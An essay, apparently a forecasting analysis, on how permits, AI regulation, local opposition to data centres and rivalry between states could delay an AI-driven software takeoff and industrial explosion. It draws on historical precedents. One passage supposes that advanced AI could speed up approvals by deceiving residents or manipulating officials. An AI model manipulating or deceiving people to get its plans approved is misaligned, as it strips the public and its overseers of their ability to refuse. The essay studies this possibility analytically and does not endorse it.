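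*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so outsiders can't check this conclusion.

How much permits matter to software progress depends on how soon a takeoff happens and how long it lasts. A takeoff in 2027 would mostly run on data centres that are already operating or well into construction, so refusing a permit today would come too late to affect it. If software progress takes five or ten years, companies will need sites and power that nobody has approved yet. Moving chips from customers to research wouldn't postpone that need for long. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a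 company already uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities, so switching everything to research would give it only about 1.5 times as much research compute.

### Approvals for AI models

Better software needs no planning permission, but a government can still require permission to develop, use or sell it. US export controls blocked two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from mid-June 2026, according to *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala, 2026). Anthropic worked with regulators and added a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block attempts to exploit the models. On 30 June, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls after reviewing the national security concerns. Access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export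 controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The block lasted a little over two weeks. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled covers a period that includes those weeks, so the company evidently kept improving its models quickly over the year. But a two-week interruption would hardly show in annual figures, so the episode is better evidence that the government can stop a model's distribution very quickly and approve it quickly once the developer has made a specific change.

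Congress was considering longer-lasting controls in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of them law, that would each let the government block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Another, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

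A rule restricting a model's release slows software progress much less than a rule restricting its internal use. A company that may not sell a model loses revenue, but if it can still use the model for research, its AI workers can keep improving the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a rule on internal use that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

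If progress is fast, a delay of weeks could slow a software takeoff about as much as a delay of years slows construction. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every six months. A wait of two or three months would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months and slow progress by 25% to 33%. If AI researchers had shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would slow progress by 67% to 75%. These are upper estimates, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

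| Approval or restriction | What it delays | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Customers' access | A little over two weeks |
| Amodei's proposal | Use of a much stronger model to build the next | 60 to 90 days |
| MONITOR Act, if passed | Release of an advanced model | Until the regulator approves |
| November 2026 lawsuit, if it succeeds | Further development of the most advanced models | Indefinite |
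| US environmental impact statement | Construction | 2.2 years, median for 2024 |
| US grid connection agreement for a power plant | Connection to the grid | Over 3 years, median |

The lawsuit in the table could cause the longest delay. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the plaintiffs want a court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. The companies can continue their work unless a judge orders otherwise. But one order could bind five of the leading developers, whereas an order against a factory usually stops only that factory.

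Software progress therefore needs fewer approvals than construction, but each one could matter more. A few companies train the most advanced models, and a national government can regulate all of those in its territory with one rule. An industrial explosion would need approval from thousands of local authorities, which would make it slower but also harder to halt everywhere at once.

Political delay slows construction but usually lets software progress continue. A factory cannot legally open without a permit, so an overloaded planning office delays it. An AI company can usually keep training models unless someone passes a law, issues an order or wins a lawsuit. Even after a law passes, it may take time to apply. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, for example, would take 18 months to start. A software takeoff lasting one year, as in *AI 2027*, could begin on the day the bill passed and finish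 before those measures applied.

Rules based on training compute also weaken as training becomes more efficient. At a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, a capability that needs 10^26 operations this year would need about 10^25 in 15 months. McCandlish says that a threshold of 10^26 can miss quite capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. Unless governments keep lowering the threshold, increasingly capable models will escape approval. The *backslashN* post raises the same concern about *AI 2040*, which relies on monitoring large computing clusters. If frontier models need fewer operations than people assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner.

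Governments could instead limit the compute that companies spend on research. Dean and Larsen's example cuts the share of compute used for improving capabilities from 66% to 20%. If research labour stayed the same, software progress would fall to about 58% of its earlier speed under Greenblatt's formula. But AI researchers also run on chips, and if research labour fell in proportion to compute, progress would fall to 30% of its earlier speed. Regulators would also have to decide which work counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer to restrict too much rather than too little, because companies could relabel capabilities research as something else.

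Such limits have some support inside the companies. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But no such limit was in force in early December 2026, so the claim that software needs few approvals was still largely true.

### Permission to use a machine that already exists

Physical automation can need permission even after the machines and their surroundings have been built. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, where they were already operating. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept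 giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

Waymo had strong evidence of safety. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Despite this good average record, regulators restricted the whole fleet over a few visible failures, so building more cars would not have helped.

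A growth model that counts each robot as productive from the day it leaves the factory would leave out delays in getting permission to operate it. These delays come after the owner has paid for the machine, when waiting is most expensive. Unlike with a building permit, an authority can withdraw permission to operate repeatedly as new problems appear.

The example applies best to robots that work among the public, such as delivery trucks, road-building machines and cranes in a city. A robot inside a fenced factory endangers far fewer strangers, and its owner may need few approvals beyond the workplace and machinery approvals that factories already have. The freeway ban was also partial. An industrial explosion could continue despite many such restrictions if robots could do most of the work on private sites, although materials would still have to move between sites.

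### Very capable AI before the physical economy changes

Suppose a software takeoff takes one year to produce AI that exceeds the best human researchers, and approvals for a new power station or mine take five years. Developers who apply when the takeoff begins will still have four years to wait when it ends. In those years, AI could transform science, programming and office work while most roads, houses and power stations stayed as they were. National output could rise far less than AI's abilities, so a government watching only growth figures could badly underestimate what AI could do.

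The physical economy would still grow while new construction waits for approval. The early gains that Forethought expects from better management and AI-directed human workers could mostly happen in buildings that already have permits. Approval delays mainly hold back the later stage, when growth needs new factories, mines and power lines.

Waiting could also make growth faster once it begins, because AI might design much better robots and factories before the authorities approve the first big sites. Alexander makes a related point about *AI 2027*, where full superintelligence begins to automate an ordinary economy, instead of slightly smarter AI automating a slightly more advanced one. Similarly, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a fixed research lag of a few years would delay a period of very rapid technological progress but not cancel it. A cap on approvals, by contrast, would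 keep limiting growth.

While waiting for approvals, AI could influence them. Alexander expects superintelligent systems to be able to raise money, win government support and buy factories. He weakly predicts that they could become more persuasive than any human, and notes that they could use this skill to build support for their plans before automation. He also expects the first robot factories to be existing car plants in ordinary cities, staffed by human workers, so the systems would need people's cooperation long before they could move to an empty desert. However, he doubts that factories could be converted in one year, as in *AI 2027*, because wartime America needed about three.

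Some of this influence would be ordinary politics done faster. An AI system could find a site that disturbs fewer people, redesign a plant to make less noise, or work out what payment would satisfy each household nearby. These would shorten the consent lag by giving people better reasons to agree. A system could also shorten it by deceiving residents or manipulating officials, but that would take away much of people's ability to refuse. A growth model would represent both cases as a shorter approval time.

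The same tools would help opponents. Today a small group of residents may be unable to afford a lawyer or an expert on groundwater. If AI could do both jobs almost for free, every project might face detailed objections and a well-argued lawsuit. Planning offices could use AI to read the objections, but while the law requires human officials and judges to make the final decisions, those people could handle only so many cases, and the queue could grow as both sides submitted more arguments.

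## Opposition to AI construction, and whether it would grow or fade as AI becomes dominant

Data centres are the part of the AI boom that people can see from their homes, and they are now among the most disputed building projects in the United States. Local governments stopped many more of them in 2026 than in 2025, but spending on their construction also nearly doubled. Recent events can therefore support quite different forecasts.

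### How many projects opposition has stopped

Three organisations publish regular counts. Data Center Watch, run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* puts the total for that quarter at 75 or more, worth about $130 billion. In the second quarter there were 45, worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Those 45 projects were over half of the large projects the group began tracking that quarter. Fortune (2026) gives the group's total for all of 2025 as at least 48 projects and $156 billion.

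Heatmap Pro, a market research service, uses a stricter measure that counts only cancellations. It found six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Heatmap News' *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) reports that the service counted at least 20 in the first quarter of 2026. By the end of September, the year's cancellations had reached $260 billion, half of it in the third quarter, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

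Relae, a climate services company, found that community opposition stopped 16 data center projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Relae valued the 16 projects at $64 billion (McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*), half of Heatmap's figure for the same three months.

| Counter | What it counts | Latest quarter | Commercial interest |
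|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed | 45 projects, $68 billion (Q2 2026) | Sells its detailed reports |
| Heatmap Pro | Projects cancelled after opposition | About $130 billion (Q3 2026) | Sells data on local risk |
| Relae | Projects stopped by opposition | 16 projects, $64 billion (Q3 2026) | Sells climate services |

The dollar totals are rough. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so Heatmap considers its total an undercount. The totals could also be too high, because an announced investment may never have had firm financing and a delayed project may still open. Companies that sell information about local opposition also have some reason to make it look serious, although Data Center Watch reported a fall from the first quarter to the second.

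It is also hard to know why a project was cancelled. Project Jarvis was a one-gigawatt data centre planned near Port St. Lucie, Florida, at a cost of up to $13.5 billion. Its developers promised to supply their own water facilities and to hide the buildings from the road. They lost a planning board vote in October 2025 but withdrew only the following February, after the governor proposed regulating AI. Heatmap accurately counts this as a cancellation after opposition, but the state's politics evidently mattered too. The cause is clearer in Relae's count of 16 projects, because local governments stopped 11 of them through formal denials or zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

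The number of opposition groups has risen much less steadily. Data Center Watch knew of 188 in mid-2025 (*Q2 2025 UPDATE*), and Fortune (2026) reports that the number rose from 396 at the end of that year to 833 by spring. The next count was 843. By then every state except Hawaii already had groups, so the slowdown may only mean that opponents were joining existing ones. One petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures.

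### Moratoria, polls and the November 2026 votes

Some local governments now pause data centre construction before anyone has proposed a project there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a six-month moratorium in Harpersville, Alabama, which had received no proposal, though neighbouring communities had. Superior, Wisconsin, paused construction for a year after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre across the state line. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month moratorium, and Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one through 2031 because it was worried about its water.

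State legislators have followed, filing more than 300 data centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states. New York's governor then started the first statewide pause on new hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that technology companies use for AI. In September, Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) listed states that might be next. Planetizen reported that some leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium after the elections.

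A moratorium can delay construction or block it indefinitely. Santa Fe County is using its 18-month moratorium to write land-use and environmental rules, after which developers may apply again. But a town that renews its moratorium every year has banned data centres in practice, and a model that treated each renewal as a one-year delay would be wrong.

In polls, most Americans oppose having a data centre nearby. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, puts local opposition above 70% and lists power bills, land, water and the threat to jobs as the reasons. TechRadar reports a lower figure in *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. According to the energy technology firm Enki AI, a March 2026 Pew Research Center survey found that more people thought data centres had a bad effect on home energy costs than a good one.

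The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity bills is more mixed. The grid operator PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and its independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of one year's payments to data centres. But Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group compared states from 2019 to 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less where demand grew faster, because more customers shared the grid's fixed costs. New demand can therefore lower bills while the grid has spare capacity and raise them once the grid has to expand, as it would have to do enormously in an industrial explosion.

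*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. They passed five full bans, 12 partial bans and, in Maine, three six-month moratoria. In Wilmington, Ohio, they rejected four measures that would have rezoned residential land for industry. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters raised the issues of energy bills, land use and local control.

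The 40-out-of-41 result doesn't show how a typical town would vote, because 21 of the measures were in Ohio, nine across the country were non-binding, and a question usually reaches the ballot where people are already angry. The measures do suggest what opponents want. Seventeen were full or partial bans. Only one, in Perry, Ohio, concerned money, and it required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks. Two others let voters decide on large projects one at a time, so a developer could still make them an attractive offer.

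Opposition has had less visible effect on who wins office. In September, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that data centres consistently decide elections, and the November results in rural counties with local data centres were mixed. Candidates of both parties still campaigned on the subject. President Trump criticised the opposition, saying that communities which refuse data centres want to end up "backwards and poor" (quoted in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, Uko, 2026).

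### Whether opposition has slowed the total

More American data-centre capacity may now be cancelled than opened. In January 2026, S&P Global forecast that American data centres would draw 82.3 gigawatts that year, 28% (about 18 gigawatts) more than in 2025. Heatmap counted at least 3.5 gigawatts of cancelled projects in the first quarter, worth $41.7 billion, or about $12 billion per gigawatt. At that ratio, the $260 billion cancelled by the end of September would be about 22 gigawatts, compared with roughly 13 or 14 gigawatts added over the same nine months. The ratio is very approximate because the later dollar figures are based on fuller data.

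Yet construction has sped up. Spending on data centre buildings, excluding the servers inside, ran at an annual pace of $85 billion according to *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* (Downing, 2026). By October the pace had reached $105.2 billion, 94% more than a year earlier, according to *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026). *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* (Industrial Info Resources) reports that project starts are still rising sharply despite cancellations and moratoria.

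Opposition could still reduce construction despite the boom. Data centres take a year or more to build, so most of the October spending went to projects that authorities had approved before cancellations surged. If the 2026 cancellations reduce total spending, the effect should appear in 2027 and 2028.

Even then, cancellations might not reduce construction much, because developers have proposed so much. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* tracks about $3 trillion of American projects due to start between 2026 and 2030. The cancellations Heatmap has counted so far equal about 9% of that. At the third quarter's pace, they would remove about 17% a year. Demand is not limiting construction, since North American customers took up a record 25 gigawatts of capacity in the first half of 2026, according to ServerNews' *ЦОД в Северной Америке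 освоили рекордные 25 ГВт* (2026).

The effect of local refusals on total construction depends on which input is scarcest. If developers are short of transformers and turbines, blocking one site frees equipment for another, and the country builds about as much as before. If they are short of sites with power and permission, each refusal reduces construction until a developer finds another site. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports an estimate that up to half of the world's data centres due in 2026 could be late, citing power and equipment shortages as well as opposition. Vincent (2026), a summary of market data from the property firm CBRE, reports that local approvals have joined power and fibre connections as a constraint, and that vacancy in the main markets has fallen to 1.4%.

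Data centre construction shows signs of moving between places. Atlanta has overtaken northern Virginia, though long waits for electricity in Virginia could explain that as well as local opposition. About half of the projects that met a backlash in 2026 were cancelled. If every site had a 50% chance of cancellation, a developer would need two attempts on average, which would delay construction but not prevent it. The odds might worsen, however, because a project that moves next door can prompt the next town to block development before the developer arrives, as Superior's moratorium illustrates.

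### Why opposition might grow

The simplest reason to expect opposition to grow is that there would be much more construction. Data centre buildings account for about 5% of American construction spending. If spending on them kept doubling every year, it would equal today's total construction spending in about four and a half years. An industrial explosion would also need mines, smelters and power lines, many of them louder and dirtier than a data centre. Some would be built on remote land, but others would reach suburbs whose residents have never had to think about such projects.

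Automation also removes jobs, a traditional reason for towns to welcome a factory. Virginia's legislative auditors found that a data centre can employ about 1,500 people at the peak of construction, but that a typical one then needs only about 50 full-time workers. A fully automated factory would need hardly any, and robots might build it. The town would still have the noise and traffic, so its reason to consent would have to be tax revenue, direct payments or cheaper goods.

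Job losses elsewhere could add to the anger. In many places, people who lose office work to AI can vote on whether a data centre is built, even though they have no vote on the AI models themselves. Workers have attacked machines over lost jobs before. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) found that riots by English farm labourers in the early 1830s were much more common in parishes where newspaper advertisements showed that farmers had threshing machines. The pattern held when they predicted the machines' locations from the soil's suitability for wheat, the crop the machines mainly threshed.

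Organised opposition also spreads as projects multiply, because a group that wins can share its petition, its lawyer and its objections about water with the next town.

### Whether payments win people over

There would be plenty of money to compensate neighbours. One per cent of the cost of Project Jarvis, shared among the nearest 10,000 households, would have come to $13,500 each. Binder expects an automated economy to become rich enough within a decade or so to give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American. But developers would have to pay neighbours early in the boom, while goods were still getting more expensive.

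British railways are an encouraging precedent, because landowners who had fought the early lines were soon promoting new ones. The House of Lords rejected the London and Birmingham Railway in 1832 after landowners objected, but Parliament approved it the next year. According to the Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles, the company first expected to pay £250,000 for its land and ended up paying £750,000. But the railway companies had to satisfy a small propertied class with great influence in Parliament, while tenants and labourers along the route had little say.

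Better measurements exist for shale gas. Landowners in the United States often own the gas under their land and receive royalties. In *The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Hydraulic Fracturing*, Bartik, Currie and colleagues (2019) compared places whose geology suited drilling with similar places nearby, before and after drilling began. Incomes and jobs rose, but so did crime, noise and traffic. They estimated from changes in wages and house prices that allowing drilling was worth about $2,500 a year to the average household, ranging from roughly zero to more than $10,000 across ten shale regions.

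People who lose from a development can still object to it when the average effect is a gain. *The Housing Market Impacts of Shale Gas Development* (Muehlenbachs, Spiller and Timmins, 2015) found that Pennsylvania homes near a shale gas well lost value if they relied on groundwater, while those with piped water gained slightly. National opposition increased while the industry grew. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans opposed to hydraulic fracturing rose from 40% in 2015 to 51% in 2016.

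Offering people money sometimes lowers their support for a project. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, interviewed 305 residents of Swiss communities where the government was considering building a nuclear waste repository. About 51% said they would accept it. When the interviewers added yearly compensation of about $2,200 to $6,500 per person, acceptance fell to 25%. Offering more to those who had refused changed only one person's mind. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that payment had displaced a sense of civic duty.

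That result is less discouraging for robot factories than it looks. Half of the Swiss residents were willing to accept the store as a public duty, but few people seem to feel a duty to host a technology company's data centre, so offering payment would risk less goodwill. Payment probably works best when it resembles ordinary income or part ownership, reaches everyone who bears the burden, and comes before a dispute starts, because a later offer can look like a bribe.

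Tax revenue has a similar limit. In Virginia's established data centre markets, the auditors found that the industry supplied up to 31% of local revenue. A county that depends on the industry that much is reluctant to drive it away. Even so, Loudoun County, which has more data centres than anywhere else, stopped approving new ones automatically in 2025 because it wanted to be more selective about them while keeping those it had.

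### How opposition changed as earlier industries grew

People often get used to what is built near them. *Wind power implementation* (Wolsink, 2007) describes a U-shaped pattern in which local support for a wind farm falls when someone proposes it and recovers after it opens. *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors* (Hoen, Firestone and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,705 people living within five miles of a turbine and found that only 8% had a negative attitude to it, though the figure was about 25% among those within half a mile. The survey can't show how much of this acceptance comes from people getting used to the turbines, since those who hated them may have moved away.

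But opposition to new wind farms increased over the same years. *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America* (Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues, 2023) looked for protests, lawsuits and other resistance to projects from 2000 to 2016, and found significant opposition to 17% of projects in the United States and 18% in Canada. The American share rose from about one in ten in the early 2000s to about one in four by 2016. People who live near existing wind farms can become less opposed to them while opposition to the industry as a whole grows, because developers keep building in places that aren't used to wind farms.

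Neighbors' attitudes toward solar farms vary with the size of the farm. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveyed 984 people living within three miles of a solar farm and found positive attitudes almost three times as common as negative ones, except near farms of more than 100 megawatts. Columbia University's Sabin Center counted 228 local restrictions on renewable energy in its 2023 report and 395 in its 2024 report, though some of the rise probably came from more thorough searching.

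The American public turned against nuclear power, but people living near existing plants seem to have stayed friendlier to it. In a 1975 Harris poll, 63% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and 19% opposed it. Support fell after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and by the early 1980s most people were opposed. In a 2005 survey for the industry, 76% of people living within ten miles of a plant said they would accept a new reactor there. Jobs and local taxes may explain part of this support, and the industry had an interest in the result. Along with opposition, rising costs and weaker electricity demand stopped orders for new plants.

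| Industry | Growth in a fast period | Doubling time | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | About 100 to 1,500 miles, 1830–1840 | 2.6 years | Landowners softened as prices rose |
| US nuclear power | 7 to 52 gigawatts, 1970–1980 | 3.5 years | Hardened nationally; milder near plants |
| US wind power | 2.4 to 39 gigawatts, 2000–2010 | 2.5 years | More new projects contested; most neighbours content |
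| US shale gas | 1.3 to 10.4 trillion cubic feet a year, 2007–2012 | 1.7 years | Hardened nationally; divided locally |
| US large solar farms | 0.9 to 21.5 gigawatts, 2010–2016 | 1.3 years | Restrictions spread, especially later |
| US data centre buildings | $54 to $105 billion a year, 2025–2026 | 1 year | Rising quickly |

Single industries have therefore doubled every year or two before, but growth that fast across a whole economy has no precedent. While shale gas grew eightfold, total American gas production rose by only about a quarter, because shale replaced some conventional drilling. Solar farms began from almost nothing. Even in its decades of fastest growth, China's economy doubled only every seven years, and its government could ignore local objections more easily than most.

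Habituation also does less to reduce opposition when growth is fast, because a larger share of factories are new. If neighbours take three years to get used to a factory and the economy doubles every year, seven-eighths of all factories would be less than three years old, so most neighbours would still be in the hostile part of Wolsink's curve. With a two-year doubling time, the share would be about 65%. At 3% growth it would be about 8%, not counting factories that replace old ones. People might adapt faster if the world changed faster, but no study has tested that.

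Experience with earlier industries suggests that opposition to a facility fades once it is finished, provided it causes no accident and its owners compensate the people it disturbs. Opposition strengthens when the next project is bigger, when people who lose out aren't compensated, or when a disaster changes what people expect. An industrial explosion would meet the conditions for fading opposition only if developers built in only a few places and paid generously from the start. Otherwise, the record suggests opposition would grow for at least the first several doublings.

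### Overriding opponents

Governments can also let a project go ahead without persuading its opponents. Voters in Denton, Texas, banned hydraulic fracturing in the city in November 2014 with 59% of the vote. Six months later the Texas legislature took away cities' power to ban it, and drilling resumed. Fortune reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre and that construction began within weeks.

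Overriding local opposition can cause a political backlash years later. Ontario took most planning power over wind farms away from its municipalities in 2009. Stokes (2016), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, compared precincts near turbines with similar ones farther away, and used wind speeds to rule out the possibility that developers had chosen areas already unfriendly to the government. The governing party lost 4 to 10 percentage points of the vote within three kilometres of a turbine. A new government cancelled 758 renewable energy contracts in 2018 and repealed the law. The override had worked for nine years, long enough for an economy that doubled annually to grow about 500-fold.

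Rivalry with another country is one reason a government might override towns that object to AI construction. Binder raises the possibility that the government will no longer depend on the people who object, which would be a more lasting reason.

### If the state no longer needs its citizens

States have always needed people to pay taxes and fight wars, and Binder argues that this need has supported political accountability. A government that loses its taxpayers' cooperation loses its income. If automated industry supplied the income and automated weapons replaced the soldiers, citizens would lose this leverage. Binder compares them to horses, which engines made unnecessary on farms and battlefields, and warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) similarly argues that institutions in general serve human interests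 partly because they need human participation.

Under this argument, even if residents hated the factories more each year, their objections might no longer delay construction.

Oil states are the obvious test, but the findings conflict. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that becoming more reliant on oil or minerals did not make a country less democratic. Both findings could hold if oil money helps existing autocrats survive but rarely overturns an established democracy. Norway, for example, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

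Even rulers with oil money spend some of it to prevent unrest. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and benefits. The government did not need its citizens' taxes, but it feared what they might do. Oil states still employ human soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. Automated policing could reduce a government's fear of its citizens, so a fully automated state may be able to ignore them more than oil states can.

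The argument is also incomplete, because residents who stop a data centre today do it through zoning law, courts and local elections, not by withholding taxes. Those powers stay in force until somebody removes them. A government that no longer needed its taxpayers could repeal such laws more safely, but in a democracy legislators would still have to vote for the repeal and then face an electorate that mostly dislikes data centres.

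Timing matters even more for the growth estimates. Suppose automated industry starts at 1% of national output and doubles every year while the rest of the economy stays the same size. It would take more than six years to overtake the rest, or just over three if it began at 10%. Until then, the government would still rely mainly on ordinary taxpayers and workers. The first big wave of factories and power lines would need permission during those years, so Binder's argument can't explain how that wave gets approved, although it could explain why nobody would be able to stop the next one some years later.

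## Whether rivalry between states would remove the delays

A government could ignore objections to new factories if it depended on automated industry instead of taxpayers, but that industry would take years to become important enough. Rivalry between states could have a similar effect much sooner. If one country builds robot factories without waiting for permits, others may decide to do the same so they don't fall behind.

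### The case that no state can keep its normal approvals

Binder argues that restrictions on an automated economy would mostly move it elsewhere. If one American state uses regulation to keep the robots out, its neighbours get the factories and the profits. If the United States gives up the technology and China doesn't, China soon has a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries gave it up, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots. Binder concludes that some country would allow them, because doing so would make it far richer within a few years.

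Binder's reasoning about bans also applies to delays. Automated factories can make weapons, and automated weapons need few soldiers, so industrial output turns into military power more directly than it does today. If output doubles every year, a government that spends two years on reviews ends up with a quarter of its rival's production. On this view, no government would accept such a gap, so each would waive its normal approvals as soon as it saw another doing so.

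Even a difference in saving could open a gap this large. *The AI industrial explosion* gives the example of two equally large countries that could each grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. Waiting for approvals can slow growth by about as much. In the toy model used earlier, a two-year wait with capital sitting idle cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.37. After two years, a country with that wait would produce less than half as much as a rival without it, and after five years about an eighth as much.

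Forethought also expects rival states to compete for the military technologies that an industrial explosion makes possible. In a Forethought interview, Binder discusses why competition would make it hard for any country to keep choosing slow growth.

Rivalry would remove the delays only if leaders recognized in time the advantage of moving faster and did not agree with their rivals to go slower. They would also need the legal power to waive the approvals that matter, and building would have to speed up once they did. The waivers would then have to survive elections and lawsuits.

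### What a head start is worth

A head start of h years multiplies a country's relative output by 2^(h/d), where d is the doubling time in years. A two-year head start therefore gives a fourfold advantage only if output doubles every year.

| Head start | Output doubles every year | Every 2 years | Every 4.3 years | Every 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.03 times |
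| 2 years | 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.06 times |
| 5 years | 32 times | 5.7 times | 2.2 times | 1.16 times |

The last column shows an ordinary rich economy, and the column before it shows an automated economy with a ten-year lag. If both rivals have slow approval processes, neither loses much by keeping them. The pressure to shorten them becomes strong only when one rival speeds up or seems about to.

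A head start also gives a smaller advantage in the first few years, when growth is slower. On Binder's timeline for electricity, the first doubling takes four years and the next takes two, so a country that started two years before its rival would generate twice as much electricity as the rival six years after it started, rather than four times as much.

What happens to the lead after that depends on whether growth keeps accelerating. If both countries grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them stays fixed. Davidson considers the alternative in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), where larger economies grow faster:

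Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time, and k sets how quickly growth accelerates. Suppose two countries start at the same size, each needs four years for its first doubling, and one begins two years late. The leader produces twice as much as the other in year six, three times as much in year seven and five times as much six months later. (The formula reaches infinity in year eight, so it can describe the acceleration but not how it ends.)

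Trade and copying make it harder for one country to keep a lead over the others. Countries that trade with each other grow partly together, and a country that is behind can copy technology instead of inventing it. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to stop others from copying, which would mean preventing its own AI companies from making very profitable sales abroad. Without such an effort, a country delayed two years by permitting could probably catch up later, provided no war came first.

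It is also uncertain how much extra output would add to a country's military power. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Rich countries take roughly 30 years to double their output, but a larger economy doesn't necessarily have better technology. India's economy is about three times the size of the Netherlands', yet the Dutch company ASML makes the world's most advanced chip-making machines. A country with nuclear missiles might also deter a rival that had four times as many drones, so its government could decide that keeping its permit requirements was an acceptable risk.

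### American factories in the Second World War

The best precedent for the race argument is American aircraft production. On 16 May 1940, as German armies advanced through France, President Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 planes a year. Production of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, a 16-fold increase, or an average of one doubling a year.

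The whole economy grew much more slowly, at about 15% a year, half the threshold for explosive growth. Aircraft makers could expand so fast partly because they took workers, metal and factories from other industries. An automated economy could make its own workers, but it would still have to expand its mines, smelters and power stations instead of taking them from other industries.

The switch took time even with a war under way in Europe. American carmakers, the country's largest industry, built more than 3.5 million cars in 1941. They stopped civilian production only in February 1942, 21 months after Roosevelt's speech, and it took the attack on Pearl Harbor two months earlier to bring about the change. In an economy that doubled every year, a 21-month delay would leave output lower by a factor of 3.4.

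The wartime government also had few approvals to remove. The National Environmental Policy Act became law only in January 1970, and the main federal laws on air and water pollution date from the same period. Land was more of an obstacle, and in March 1942 Congress let the government take immediate possession of property it was forcing owners to sell. The war is therefore good evidence of how fast a country can build under light rules, but much weaker evidence of whether a country would suspend heavy ones.

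Shortages soon replaced politics as the main limit, and more waivers would not have produced the missing steel and copper. By late 1942, government economists had worked out that the military's plans for 1943 required more than the economy could produce, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut them from about $93 billion to $80 billion.

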